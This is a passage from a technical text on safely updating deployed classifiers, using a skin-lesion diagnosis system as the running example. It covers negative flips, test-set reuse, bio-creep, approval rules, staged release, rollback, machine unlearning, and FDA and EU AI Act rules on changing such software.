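Overall accuracy can rise while the system gets worse for some patients. Suppose a candidate classifier is 3 percentage points more accurate than the current one for 90% of patients and 20 points less accurate for the other 10%, say those with dark skin. Overall accuracy rises by 0.7 points. The team therefore needs separate results for different groups of patients.

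| Test | What the team measures |
|---|---|
| Old classes | Accuracy on each original class, with the new class among the possible answers |
| New class | The share of carcinomas that the system accepts and names correctly, and how often it calls another lesion a carcinoma |
| Subgroups | The same figures for each skin tone, age group, clinic and camera |
| Sentinel set | Whether the system still accepts or rejects each fixed item as it must, and how far the scores have moved |
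| Negative flips | Inputs that the old version got right and the candidate gets wrong |

Negative flips need their own test because two equally accurate versions can make different mistakes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate over $N$ test inputs as

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,\mathrm{old}} = y_i \ \text{ and } \ \hat{y}_i^{\,\mathrm{new}} \neq y_i\right]$$

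where $y_i$ is the correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ is a version's answer. They compared two ImageNet classifiers that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the pictures. If half of those disagreements are new mistakes, replacing one classifier with the other breaks 5.2% of the answers without changing the accuracy at all.

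Adding classes makes flips more likely. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), Ricci, Biondi and colleagues trained a network on half the classes in CIFAR-100 and then trained a new one on all of them. Error on the old classes rose from 33.3% to 40.4%. The new network got 14.0% of the old-class pictures wrong where the old network had been right, and corrected the old network's mistakes on about 7%. On ImageNet they also switched to a larger network, and error on the old classes fell from 25.6% to 22.3%. Even so, about 1,500 of the 25,000 test pictures (6.1%) went from right to wrong. Flips also occur when both versions start from the same pretrained model. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high flip rate after fine-tuning such a model on the old and new data together.

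Published flip rates aren't always comparable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, counts flips only among the cases that the old version got right. On that basis, the 14.0% for CIFAR-100 becomes 21%. The study found no universal signal that predicts which cases will flip, so a team has to look for flips by running both versions on stored, labelled inputs.

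In a system with an OOD detector, an update can also flip the decision to accept an input. If the old version sent a carcinoma to the dermatologist and the candidate reports it as a melanoma, the patient may get the wrong treatment. If the old version diagnosed a melanoma and the candidate refers it, the dermatologist has one more case to review. The team should count these two kinds of flip separately.

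Running both versions on the same pictures also makes a decline easier to detect, a point that *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) credits to Yadav and Bottou. Suppose the old version recognises 160 of 200 melanomas and the candidate recognises 148. If the team compares only the totals, two equally good versions would show a drop that large about 8% of the time. If the team compares the results picture by picture and finds that the candidate missed 20 melanomas the old version recognised and recognised 8 the old version missed, that probability is about 2%.

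Ricci and colleagues reduce flips by making training harder for the old classes. During training, they add a fixed bonus to the raw score of every new class. Suppose melanoma is an old class and carcinoma a new one, and an image of a melanoma gets a raw score of 3 for melanoma and 1 for carcinoma. Softmax would normally give melanoma 88%, which leaves little to correct. With a bonus of 4, the carcinoma score becomes 5 and melanoma gets only 12%, so training keeps pushing the two classes apart. The bonus is dropped when the classifier goes into use, but the old classes keep the extra distance. The network also learns to imitate the old version and a new model trained normally on all the classes, mainly where those models are right.

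On CIFAR-100, this lowered the flip rate from 14.0% to 9.3% and the error on old classes from 40.4% to 34.3%. Overall error fell only from 39.1% to 38.6%, so error on the new classes must have risen from about 38% to about 43%. A clinic that used this method might preserve accuracy on melanomas partly by losing accuracy on the carcinomas it had just added.

### Why a test set wears out

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy only if nobody has used it to shape the candidate. When a team uses one version's test results to adjust the next, some of the adjustments will fit accidental features of the test pictures, so the measured accuracy will rise faster than the real accuracy.

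*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows how reusing a held-out set can overstate a classifier's accuracy. The data had 10,000 variables and randomly assigned labels, so no classifier could average more than 50% accuracy on new data. A simulated analyst kept only variables that appeared related to the labels in both the training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. On the same held-out set, the classifier's accuracy was over 63%.

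The variables that survived the check matched the held-out labels slightly by chance, with an average shift of about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. Across 500 such variables, the shifts add up to 7.6, against a random spread of $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22. That total is a third of the spread, which is enough to get 63% of the answers right.

According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the error of the estimates from a test set of $n$ examples in theory grows at most like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ if the team chooses all $k$ candidates in advance, but can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ if each choice depends on earlier results. For 50 candidates, ignoring constants, the second figure is 3.6 times the first.

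In practice, reuse has often done much less harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* describes how Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after years of public competition on the old ones. Models did somewhat worse on the new pictures, but little or none of the drop came from overfitting to the old test sets, and newer models still did better than older ones. However, the old test sets had at least 10,000 pictures each, while a clinic may have a few hundred.

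The risk is serious for small test sets. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tested 50 modifications on the same 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so every modification made it worse. Whenever a change passed, the developer changed the model further in the same direction. Using an ordinary test with a 10% error rate each time, the developer approved at least one inferior version in 75% of the runs. By the end, the tests indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

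The remedy is to tell developers only whether a candidate passed, which limits how much they can learn about the test cases, and to make all the tests share one error budget. Because each new candidate can depend on earlier results, 15 tests in a row can lead to 32,767 different candidates, even with yes-or-no answers. Dividing a 10% budget equally among them would leave 0.0003% for each, and hardly any would pass.

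The researchers therefore recycle the budget, so that when a candidate passes, the share spent on it goes to later candidates. In their simulations, 80% of it went to the next candidate and 80% of the remainder to the one after that. Specifying an updating plan in advance helps further, because the procedure can then account for how closely the real candidates resemble the planned ones. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests, the average number of useful updates approved was two with a standard correction, 4.5 with simple recycling and 5.5 with recycling and a plan. The final AUROC was 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with the standard correction.

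A team can also replace the test set. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a development set after a round of use. This is easier in an update loop because the audit sample and the review queue supply newly labelled inputs every month. The team can reserve a random share of both for the next test, weighted so that flagged inputs don't dominate. The team can't routinely replace sentinels in this way because they need to stay the same across updates. But if the team adjusts a candidate until it passes the sentinels, they also effectively become training data, and the team needs a new group.

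### Bio-creep

Even with fresh test data, a team can be misled if it compares each candidate with the wrong version. Drug researchers call this problem *bio-creep*. It can occur in trials that aim to show a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial uses the latest approved drug for comparison, small losses can add up over successive drugs, even though each drug is almost as good as the one before.

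Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, showed that software updates carry the same risk, and that it is greater than for drugs because updates are quick and cheap. They measure a diagnostic program by its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears. Version $f'$ is an acceptable replacement for version $f$ if

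$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon \ \text{ for every measure } k, \qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one}$$

where $m_k$ is the value of a measure and $\epsilon$ is the margin of tolerated loss. This definition is reasonable for a single update. A clinic may want to detect more melanomas even if it has to accept a few more false alarms.

Suppose the margin is 0.05 and both measures start at 0.80. Each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

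| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable beside the previous version? | Acceptable beside the first version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | | |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 0.7375 | 0.7375 | Yes | No |

Each update brings a real improvement and loses only half of what the margin allows. But every pair of updates lowers both measures by 0.0125, so after ten updates both are down by 0.0625. The program then misses about 62 more of every 1,000 diseased patients than it did at the start. Comparing each update with the first version reveals the problem at the second update, which is worse on both measures.

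This pattern can occur without bad intentions. Feng, Emerson and Simon mention developers who simplify a model, make it cheaper to run or repeatedly overfit to their training data. The same arithmetic applies to an OOD detector if the two measures are the share of known inputs accepted and the share of foreign inputs rejected.

### Which version to compare with

Feng, Emerson and Simon tested several approval rules in simulations. Of the simplest rules, one approved every update and the other approved none. Two others required an update to be acceptable compared with either the last approved version or the first, with a 5% error rate per test. A stricter rule required it to be acceptable compared with all versions approved so far, and limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. They call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with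 at least one earlier approved version.

The table shows three of the simulations. In the first, proposals followed the bio-creep pattern. In the second, they improved for 15 steps, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In the third, the developers kept retraining on a growing set of data. The figure for bad approvals is the highest expected number in any window.

| Rule | Bio-creep pattern: bad approvals | Final sensitivity | Worse and better in turn: bad approvals | Final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity |
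|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Every update | – | – | 15.00 | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Beside the last version | 1.18 | 0.715 | 0.02 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Beside the first version | 0.06 | 0.779 | 6.30 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Beside all versions, limited budget | 0 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

Comparing candidates with the last version allowed bio-creep, as expected. Sensitivity fell, and specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719. Comparing candidates with the first version mostly prevented this, but failed in the second simulation because the first version was so poor that nearly any later one looked acceptable beside it. The system then lost much of the improvement it had gained. Comparing each candidate with every approved version protects both the initial performance and the later gains.

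Under the stricter rule, each proposal uses part of the budget of 0.2, or about 0.013 if the shares are equal. The program compares the proposal with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Making several comparisons requires no further correction, because a bad update can pass only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. The proposal's share returns to the budget when the proposal leaves the window.

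The strict rule slows improvement, since a test with a smaller error rate needs more data. In a simulation with growing data, average sensitivity was 0.825 under the strict rule and 0.922 when every update went straight into use. The final versions reached 0.952 and 0.958, so the strict rule mainly delayed the benefit to patients. In another simulation, each proposal improved both measures by 0.04. Average sensitivity was 0.753 under the strict rule, 0.771 when proposals were compared with the last version, and 0.790 with immediate approval. A variant that adds budget whenever a version proves strictly better averaged 0.757.

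No automatic rule of this kind can control errors forever without rejecting many good updates, because an error budget that has to last indefinitely runs out. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic rule handle the updates in between. For a classifier with a growing known set, that review would be a natural time for the owner of the scope statement to approve the cumulative change.

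The comparisons must also cover the same task. When the clinic adds basal cell carcinoma to the scope, it should compare the old and new versions on the four original lesion types and set a separate minimum for carcinomas.

### When the population changes

These rules assume that if one version is better than another this month, it will be better next month too. Feng, Emerson and Simon tested what happens when this is false, in one simulation where every proposed update was worse than the approved version on average but better at certain times. The strict rule approved an average of 0.8 of these updates per run, and average sensitivity fell to 0.687, compared with 0.712 for a system that never updated. A candidate trained on pictures from a new camera could be approved in the same way during a month when the clinic with that camera was unusually busy.

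They point out that a mistake is hard even to define in these conditions, since an approval that looks bad at one time may look very good at the next. They advise checking that the ranking of versions stays reasonably constant before relying on the rules.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes limiting the system's average loss over time instead of counting bad approvals. The method also lets the system abstain for a fixed penalty. A system with an OOD detector can already abstain by sending an input to a dermatologist.

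The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from "always abstain" to "approve everything", and gives each one a weight. After each batch of labelled data, it updates the weight $w_j$ of strategy $j$ according to that strategy's loss $\ell_j$:

$$w_j \leftarrow \frac{w_j\, e^{-\lambda \ell_j}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{-\lambda \ell_i}}$$

Suppose abstaining has a loss of 0.10 per batch, approving everything has a loss of 0.30, and the two strategies start with equal weights. With $\lambda = 1.6$, the average value in Feng's simulations, the weight of "approve everything" falls from 50% to 42% after one batch and to 17% after five. The system's answers come from a mixture of versions in these proportions, so it abstains more often as the weight of abstaining grows.

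Feng proves that, with suitable settings, the method keeps the expected average loss below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin. In the simulations, that margin was 60% of the loss assigned to abstaining. The proof allows the population to change in response to the approvals, but only by a limited amount from one step to the next. With 12 strategies, the method matched or beat the best single strategy in all four simulations.

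Feng also tried the method on real records, with simulated developers. For deaths in intensive care between 2009 and 2019, the first model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 when nobody updated it, while the method kept the average loss near 0.08. Approving every quarterly update did slightly better, at 0.075, but would have given no protection against bad updates. On Yelp reviews, an unchanged model's loss rose from 0.85 to 1.15, and the method did nearly as well as repeated testing, the best strategy there.

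This only partly solves the earlier problem. Even with a limit on the average, the model can do badly in some months or for some groups of patients. The method also needs correct labels for a representative sample at every step, and a new camera could change the images by more than the proof allows. But Feng is right that refusing to update isn't safe either, since the losses of the unchanged models rose.

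### Releasing in stages

Even a careful test uses past inputs, so the candidate may still behave unexpectedly on new ones. A team can limit the resulting harm by first running the candidate silently. Both versions process every new input, but the clinic sees only the old version's answers.

Silent running is especially informative for an OOD detector because reviewers still check everything the old version flags. In the example of 10,000 inputs a month, the old version flags 2,300. Suppose the candidate would have accepted 300 of these, and reviewers find that 240 are known and 60 are foreign. The team learns without any extra reviews that the update would cut false alarms from 400 to 160 and add 60 wrong acceptances to the existing 100. If the candidate catches none of those 100, its wrong acceptance rate will be 8% instead of 5%. After release, only the audit could reveal the 60 new mistakes.

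The team has to review a sample of the inputs that the old version accepts but the candidate would flag, because these have no labels yet. It should also review a sample of the inputs that both versions accept but give different diagnoses for. Silent running can't show how people respond to the new answers, for example whether dermatologists stop checking them.

In the next stage, the candidate classifies a small, random share of real cases, such as 5%. The team should assign patients rather than individual pictures to each version, so that nobody gets answers about the same lesion from two versions. Feng's method makes a similarly gradual change by averaging the predictions of several versions.

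A share of 5% means 500 inputs a month, of which about 100 are foreign. If reviewers check everything the candidate accepts, they will review about 385 extra inputs, the same number as in an ordinary 5% audit. They should find about 5 wrong acceptances if the candidate is as good as the old version and 10 if it is twice as bad.

The team needs to write down its stop rule before this stage begins, while nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. A rule of stopping at the tenth wrong acceptance in a month, for example, would stop a sound version about 3% of the time and catch a version twice as bad a little more than half the time. Stopping at the 17th in two months would still stop a sound version about 3% of the time, but would catch the bad one nearly four times in five. The team can check the count every day without causing more false stops, because the count never goes down. Some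 events should stop the release at once, such as the system accepting a must-reject sentinel.

Stopping an update is useful only if the team can restore the old version quickly. To do this, the team has to save the classifier, the score, the example stores, the calibration set, the threshold and the scope statement together as one release. Restoring only part of a release can be worse than doing nothing, because an old threshold has no clear meaning with a new score.

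Rolling back doesn't correct answers that patients have already received. If the log records which version gave each answer, the team can run the restored version on every input the withdrawn version accepted and send any cases where the two disagree to a dermatologist. The old version may have become unsuitable, for instance if the clinic has since replaced its cameras. In that case, the safe fallback is to send every input to a person until the team has a version that passes testing.

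### Taking back a mistaken addition

Suppose the audit finds that the system called several carcinomas melanomas, and the team traces the problem to one reviewer who approved carcinomas as melanomas for two weeks. To undo this, the team needs a record for each added example: where the picture came from, why it went to review, who labeled it and how, which version of the scope statement applied, and which releases used the example. The team can use the source and reviewer to find similar mistakes, and the list of releases to identify which versions it can no longer trust.

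Some methods make removal easy. In a detector that stores individual examples, the team deletes the wrong ones. In a classifier that stores class averages, such as the one built by Kaymak and colleagues, it can reverse the update. If a class has $n$ examples with average $\mu$, removing an example with features $z$ gives

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{n\mu - z}{n-1}$$

In the earlier example, removing the fifth picture gives $(5 \times 2.4 - 4.0)/4 = 2.0$, exactly the old average.

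Deleting a mistaken example can leave its indirect effects in place. Abbas and colleagues' novelty gate admits a patch only if the store contains nothing similar, so a wrong patch may have kept out correct ones that arrived later. The team can fix this by rebuilding the store from the log without the mistake. It also needs to recheck later approvals. In the chain of approvals from 11.2 to 16.0, the reviewer approved 12.4 only because 11.2 had already been approved, and removing only 11.2 would leave the detector's upper limit at 17.

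A mistaken example can't be deleted from a retrained network, because every example has influenced the same parameters. The most reliable way to undo the mistake is to restore the last release from before it, add the later examples that are still valid, retrain, and set a new threshold. For a small classifier this may take less than an hour, as it did for Lukina and colleagues' CIFAR10 network and its monitor.

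Retraining removes only the mistakes that the team has found. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes this point about *corrective unlearning*, the task of removing the effects of bad training data when only some of the bad examples are known. The share found is

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{bad examples found}}{\text{all bad examples}}$$

Suppose the team has found 30 carcinomas among the reviewer's approved melanomas, and 200 of that reviewer's approvals remain unchecked. A second reviewer looks at a random 50 of these and finds 3 more carcinomas, which suggests about 12 among the 200. If so, the team had found only about 71% of the carcinomas (30 of 42) before this check, and it makes sense to review the other 150 approvals before retraining.

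If the record doesn't show the cause, a program can search for it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. From as little as one affected test case, the method identifies suspicious training examples, and the developers retrain without them. It did better than five other detection methods at undoing several kinds of deliberate data poisoning. Scattered accidental mistakes may be harder to trace because they have less in common.

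### How well machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Exact methods give the same result as retraining. One of them, SISA, divides the data among several models so that only the affected one needs retraining. Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters, which is faster but doesn't guarantee the same result as retraining. Much of this research is about protecting privacy when a person asks a company to delete their data.

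*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods in six situations, with its main results on CIFAR-10. Even leading methods, including winners of an unlearning competition, worked well in some situations and poorly in others. Success at removing poisoned data depended heavily on the type of poisoning. No single measure was enough to judge a method, because a method that removes the bad data may damage the rest of the model. Of the 49 papers reviewed, 31% didn't provide the code needed to repeat the experiments.

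Methods designed for privacy can fail at correction because the goals differ. Privacy only requires the model to behave as if it had never seen a picture. A clinic needs the model to stop calling similar carcinomas melanomas, even if some of the wrongly labelled ones are still in its data. *Potion* (2024) reports that when Goel and colleagues tested well-known methods on this task, SCRUB and Bad Teacher failed, while SSD had limited success and severely damaged the model.

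*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* cites Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) as finding that existing unlearning methods deteriorate rapidly when developers have identified less than 80% of the bad examples. At 71%, the clinic would be below that level. The methods also fail against large-scale or deliberate corruption.

The kind of mistake probably also matters. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) sets up tests with random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes, and a hidden pattern that triggers one answer. In each test, the developers know between 10% and 100% of the bad examples. Carcinomas approved as melanomas are most like the swapped labels. Unlike random errors, the carcinomas left among the melanomas all train the network to make the same mistake.

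Given this record, unlearning is hard to justify for a classifier the team can retrain in hours. For a much larger model it could serve as a temporary repair, but the repaired model is a new candidate and has to pass every test an ordinary update would. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* provides a useful extra test, which is to run the model on the mislabelled examples and count how many now get their correct labels. For the clinic, the correct result for those carcinomas is a referral to the dermatologist, unless the scope statement now includes them.

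## Legal rules on changing a deployed classifier

An update that passes all of a team's tests can still be illegal to release. In the United States and the European Union, someone outside the company usually has to assess diagnostic software before it goes on sale, and that assessment covers a particular version and purpose. Because an update loop keeps producing new versions, both jurisdictions let developers describe future changes in advance and have them assessed along with the original product. A significant change outside that description usually needs a new assessment.

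### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a description a *predetermined change control plan*. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can make changes that follow an authorised plan without another submission to the agency. In its guidance for AI products, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The version now in force, from August 2025, keeps all three parts.

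| Part | What FDA asks for | What the skin-lesion team might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it, and how often it will happen | Retraining twice a year on pictures from cameras that meet a stated standard |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set beforehand | Two dermatologists label each picture independently; sensitivity to melanoma stays within 2 points of the original |
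| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect | Whether accepting more cameras lets more carcinomas pass |

If a new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and hold back the change. The manufacturer can repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

An authorised plan is binding, although the guidance is not. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can make its product legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and therefore unlawful to sell. Most changes to the plan also need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

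The protocol covers human review as well as software. FDA suggests that manufacturers state how many clinicians determine the correct labels, what information they see and how they settle disagreements. It also asks how manufacturers will keep developers from learning too much about a reused test set, prevent malicious additions to the data, and decide when to restore an earlier version. In one FDA hypothetical, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to establish the correct answers by a method not in its protocol. The change needs a new submission, even though it is listed in the plan. By the same reasoning, a team that promised two independent reviewers but dropped to one to clear a backlog could probably no longer release its retrained classifier under the plan.

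Example stores such as CHILD's raise a further difficulty, because they change later scores as soon as a physician answers, which leaves no time to test each change. FDA will consider plans for software that applies updates automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on how far those updates can go. CHILD has such a boundary, since its correction can move a score by at most 0.16, but the team would still have to show that the system is safe across that whole range.

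Few machine-learning medical devices have a predetermined change control plan so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one, including 15 in radiology. A plan gives the manufacturer permission to update its device, but the manufacturer may never use it.

### Which version the law treats as the baseline

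FDA recommends testing each modified version against both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original protects against bio-creep.

A series of small losses can pass both comparisons and still erase an earlier improvement. Suppose the original program detects 70% of melanomas, and the first update raises this to 90%. Each later update loses 2 points, and the plan tolerates a loss of 3. After ten such updates the program is back at 70%, though each update passed both comparisons. Feng, Emerson and Simon propose comparing each candidate with every approved version. That would have stopped the second of the ten updates, which leaves the program 4 points below its best. FDA doesn't set the tolerated loss. Its examples use a letter, which the manufacturer replaces with a number.

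At least one manufacturer has described an update it made under a plan. The update was to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the manufacturer had to show that results for subgroups of patients were not meaningfully worse than the previous version's.

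The law also limits which version of an updated device a competing product can be compared with. Most AI devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found that 1,553 of 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026 took this route. If the older device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before the planned changes. An updated version can be used for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission. A series of updates that FDA hasn't reviewed individually therefore can't lower the standard for other products.

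### Intended use as the limit of a plan

By statute, changes made under a plan must keep the product within its *intended use*, the general purpose for which FDA authorised it. FDA also generally expects the product to stay within its *indications for use*, which describe the disease or condition and the patients concerned. It considers most changes to the indications too hard to judge in advance, though it may allow some, such as naming another device that works with the product. These limits resemble a scope statement, but the developer can't revise them alone.

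*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists "slight adaptations in the intended use" among the changes that a plan can cover. That is looser than the statute. FDA gives a narrower example, in which a manufacturer retrains its program to work better for a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

One hypothetical case in the guidance is close to the running example. A manufacturer has validated its skin-lesion software with one camera, and its plan allows phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two phones without a new submission if they meet the specification and the software performs equally well on them. Adding a thermal camera requires a new submission because the plan does not cover it. A version for patients to use themselves also requires one, because it introduces risks that the plan does not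 address.

The guidance has no example of adding a diagnosis to a skin-lesion classifier. The table applies the guidance's text to the clinic's options and does not report FDA decisions.

| Change | Probable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the four known lesion types from a new camera | Could fall within a plan | The input is of the same kind and the diagnoses stay the same; the plan must specify the camera and the tests |
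| Storing basal cell carcinomas as counterexamples | Could fall within a plan | The system refers more of them to a dermatologist but diagnoses nothing new |
| Adding basal cell carcinoma as a fifth diagnosis | Probably needs a new submission | The product would identify another disease, which probably changes its indications for use |

The closest precedent for the fifth diagnosis is a hypothetical program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Its manufacturer retrains it on the same pictures to detect a collapsed lung as well, and the new function is as accurate as the old one. The manufacturer still needs a new submission because the plan didn't include that function. Writing the carcinoma into the plan from the start might not help, because FDA is reluctant to approve new indications in advance. A new submission might not be needed if the original indications covered skin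 cancer in general. A manufacturer can ask FDA for its view before submitting anything. Until FDA authorises the new diagnosis, the system can keep sending carcinomas to the dermatologist.

Regulators elsewhere are also moving towards limiting plans to a device's original intended use. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), published in August by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national agencies coordinate their rules, limits plans in this way. Some regulators don't accept plans at all, so a manufacturer that sells in several countries can't assume that one plan will work in all of them. In the United States, FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. The agency has made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to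 prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### When the EU rules start to apply

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most medical AI as high-risk and adds its requirements to those of existing medical-device law.

As of December 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The later date should apply to the skin-lesion classifier even if a company sells it as software alone, because it is high-risk as a medical device. The delay was partly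 meant to give companies the technical standards before they have to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain Articles 12, 14 and 15, on logging, human oversight and robustness. Article 43, on assessing a system before sale, is in section 5. But that assessment is for compliance with the postponed requirements, so in practice there is little to assess until they apply.

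Article 111 of the EU AI Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the requirements start, until their design changes significantly. An update can therefore bring an old system under the Act. Retraining on more pictures of the same kinds of lesions seems unlikely to do this, but rebuilding the classifier to add a fifth diagnosis might.

### Planned changes and substantial modification

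Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider (the company responsible for the system) didn't plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change isn't substantial under Article 43 if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

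The result for the new camera is much the same as in the United States. If the provider described the retraining and its effect on performance at the start, it can probably go ahead without a new assessment. Adding a fifth diagnosis probably changes the intended purpose. Article 3 leaves some doubt about whether planning ahead could exempt such a change, but under recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system whose purpose changes counts as a new one.

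That recital also describes systems that continue to learn as adapting *automatically*. The skin-lesion loop may not count as such a system, because people approve the examples and release each version. The general definition of substantial modification excludes planned updates either way, but the classification matters more for Article 15, whose rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn.

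If the clinic buys its classifier from a company and then updates it with carcinoma examples itself, it may take on the company's role as provider. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and assumes all of a provider's duties.

### Feedback loops, oversight and logs

Article 15 defines a feedback loop as biased outputs influencing the inputs for future operations. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible, and address any that remain. A detector that labels its own data is the clearest example. Human review weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Audit samples and hiding predictions from reviewers weaken it further, but the Article doesn't prescribe a method. It separately requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

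Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override its answers and stop it, and they must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Letting a dermatologist reject the system's diagnosis meets part of this requirement. The Article doesn't require anyone to approve each addition to the known set or to review the additions as a whole.

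Under Article 12, the system must automatically record events, including those that help identify risks or substantial modifications. Providers and users must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. Six months may be too short for an update loop. If a team discovers in December that a reviewer approved carcinomas as melanomas in January, it needs the January logs to find the patients who got wrong answers from later versions of the classifier.

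### What the rules leave to the developer

None of these documents sets a numerical limit on cumulative widening. FDA asks for the cumulative impact of all planned changes, and IMDRF says manufacturers should also keep monitoring cumulative changes and confirm that the evidence still supports the intended use. Neither specifies how to measure the movement of an acceptance region. Many classifiers outside medicine, such as a detector of scratched tiles, face no comparable rules.

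A well-written plan can still limit boundary drift, because its specification stays fixed. If the plan sets a minimum camera specification, the team has to compare every phone with that specification, not with the last phone it approved. This limits drift only in the properties that the plan names. If the plan specifies resolution but not lighting, approvals can still drift towards darker and darker rooms.

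The team can also write its own limits into the plan, such as a maximum distance from the original examples or a maximum share of must-reject sentinels that the system may accept. Once FDA authorises the plan, these limits have legal force because exceeding them would depart from the plan. But manufacturers also have a reason to make the limits loose, since changing them later will usually take a new submission.

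## Results from update loops in use

Researchers tested CHILD, active monitoring and ASAT on benchmark collections, using the collections' own labels in place of reviewers' answers. Other teams have updated classifiers with inputs from working cameras, observatories and computer networks. Some did this live, while others replayed past data, feeding stored inputs with known labels to the loop as if the inputs were just arriving.

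### Adding 15 classes to a wildlife classifier

*Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that identifies the animal in each picture from 60 motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. New species appear in the park. Leopards have returned on their own, and conservationists have reintroduced African wild dogs.

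The system flags pictures with a low energy score, which it computes from the classifier's raw outputs $f_i$:

$$s(x) = T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

At first, $T$ was 1.5 and the system accepted pictures with energy scores above 13.7. Unlike the softmax probability, the energy score depends on the size of the outputs as well as the gaps between them. A picture with outputs of 18, 12 and 9 and one with outputs of 9, 3 and 0 both have a softmax probability of 99.7% for the top class. But their energy scores are 18.0 and 9.0, so the system would accept the first picture and flag the second.

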